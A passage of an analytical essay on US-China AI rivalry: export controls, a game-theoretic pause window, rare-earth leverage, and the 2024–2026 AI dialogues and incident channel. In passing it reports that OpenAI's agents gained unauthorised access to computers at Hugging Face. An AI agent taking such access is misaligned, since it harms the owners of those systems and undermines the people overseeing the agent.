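| Time to catch up if the leader halts | 6.9 months | 12 months |

The controls would widen the visible gap by only six weeks, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn, but they would add five months to the response window during a pause. Controls can therefore work well even when the visible gap is small.

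Under Gan's payoffs, Gan's pause agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months between the leader's halt and the follower catching up. A gap of three months would be too small. The follower would catch up in less than four months if it had narrowed the gap through its own research, or in about six months if its own research had stayed at 0.2 units a month and it had narrowed the gap by learning faster from the leader. With a gap of six to seven months, the window would be about a year or more and the agreement could start. China's progress towards self-reliance could therefore undermine an agreement well before China took the lead.

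### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, and China announced new controls on rare-earth exports. That October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a one-year truce. China postponed the new controls, according to 24 Chasa's *Белият дом*, a Bulgarian version of a Kyodo news agency report. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms.

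In this case one country's strength won some restraint from the other. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, says that at the core of the truce, each side pledged not to take steps the other saw as major escalations, particularly new controls on chips or rare earths. China could withdraw its threat if the United States complied, a feature Schelling thought essential. A chip ban that the United States has no intention of lifting gives China no comparable reason to change its behaviour.

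It is less clear that rare earths led to the H200 concession. The timing fits, since the new policy came less than three months after the truce, but Nvidia also wanted Chinese customers. The truce also did not restore normal trade. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would address American concerns about shortages, but The Financial News (2026) noted there was no specific agreement. In September the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to a White House summary in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

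China's rare-earth leverage also failed to stop the rule on overseas data centres, which BIS released three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If the American government put the rule's benefit at 10 and the harm from a new rare-earth cut-off at 30, it would go ahead as long as it thought the chance of a cut-off was below one in three. It had some reason to think the chance was that low, because a cut-off would also end a truce that China values.

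China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described China's suspended ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States as an early test of its resolve, because the suspension was due to expire in late November. Even where such leverage worked, it restrained only trade measures, and neither country agreed to slow its AI development in exchange for minerals or chips.

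### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation consisted mainly of technical experts and the Chinese one of political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary echoed the point. MacCarthy and Schonander note that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Neither was tempted to break the promise, so it could hold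 without verification, but this also makes it poor evidence that they could keep a promise to forgo something they want.

The statement also leaves much undefined. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University regards it as a clear red line and a foundation for further cooperation. But in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two sides to decide which uses of AI are acceptable at each step in the use of nuclear weapons, and he expects distrust and verification problems to make this difficult.

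Talks resumed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. According to Lee, Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies could develop such tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

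The governments also announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. The United States emphasised practical deals, while China emphasised a general doctrine for the relationship.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

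When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence") and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next exchange was scheduled for November. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the date as "by November". In the Chinese account, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

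Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would trigger a call or what each side would have to disclose. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at the AI platform Hugging Face.

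During a pause, a government falsely accused of cheating could use such a channel to respond before the other government restarted its own programme. But the channel would help only if each side believed the other, and a government that had cheated would also use it to deny cheating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports describe talks between the leaders rather than a session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place separately. Bessent announced the main result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the Chinese account, reported in Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control.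 That account does not include the specific point about military operations.

Even under Bessent's description, the understanding would let a commander approve an operation once and leave the choice of targets to software. The two governments may also disagree about which operations are "major". Unlike the nuclear statement, this promise could become hard to keep, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that does not.

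Apart from general commitments to cooperate, the promises come to this:

| When | What the two governments promised | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | To maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Very little, because the procedures and software are secret |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Whether the two sides meet |
| September 2026 | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and set up a channel for AI incidents | Whether the channel works, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
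| November 2026, by Bessent's account | To involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and begin no major operation without one | Very little, for the same reason as in 2024 |

Neither the United States nor China has promised to limit or disclose its chips, data centres or training runs. The two countries also did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. It would have required little of them, since it contains no common limits on risk and calls for outside testing only "where appropriate".

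The Shenzhen summit also included a three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, which produced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump had called for three-way arms control negotiations in September. China has been expanding its nuclear forces. In 2023 the American defence department estimated that China had about 500 warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. If Fearon is right that a secure arsenal protects a state that falls behind in AI, this expansion, whatever its purpose, may do more for China's safety than any of the statements on AI.

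### How the two tracks fit together

So far the talks have not interfered with the competition. Bessent said the understanding on military AI would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Xi has called for human control and risk management but has also asked for access to better chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

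MacCarthy and Schonander recommend separate talks in which technical experts share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining over export controls or limits on AI. This would protect the dialogue from trade disputes and let each side adopt safety measures for its own reasons. But a compute agreement would require the kind of bargain they rule out. China is unlikely to accept a limit on its data centres while the United States restricts its access to chips, and the United States is unlikely to lift the restrictions without a limit it can verify.

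The record fits several of the theories, which makes it a weak test of any one of them. American controls led China to seek greater self-reliance and use its own leverage, as the security dilemma predicts. But China would have wanted its own chips anyway, and two states that merely had incompatible goals would have behaved similarly. Coe and Vaynman's theory can explain why the governments have agreed only to measures that require no inspections, but a simpler explanation is that neither wants to slow down.

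Public statements cannot settle which explanation is right, because a government could endorse human control of AI whether it would accept a verified limit or only wanted its rival to relax. Its response to a concrete offer would be more informative. If its rival proposed that both countries limit their large data centres and allow inspections, the response would give some indication of whether the government feared being cheated or hoped to win.

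Both governments could also be doing things that public sources do not show. Benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test, and export records do not show what a military data centre computes. Most of the kind of sabotage MAIM predicts would be covert, so the public record cannot confirm it or rule it out. No one knows how China's AI industry would have developed with unlimited access to American chips, or whether the 2025 truce would have held without China's control of rare earths.

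The next tests begin with the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the leaders planned to meet again, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The trade truce, which they have already extended once, runs until 10 January 2027, and the 90-day deadline for existing overseas data centres falls in mid-February.
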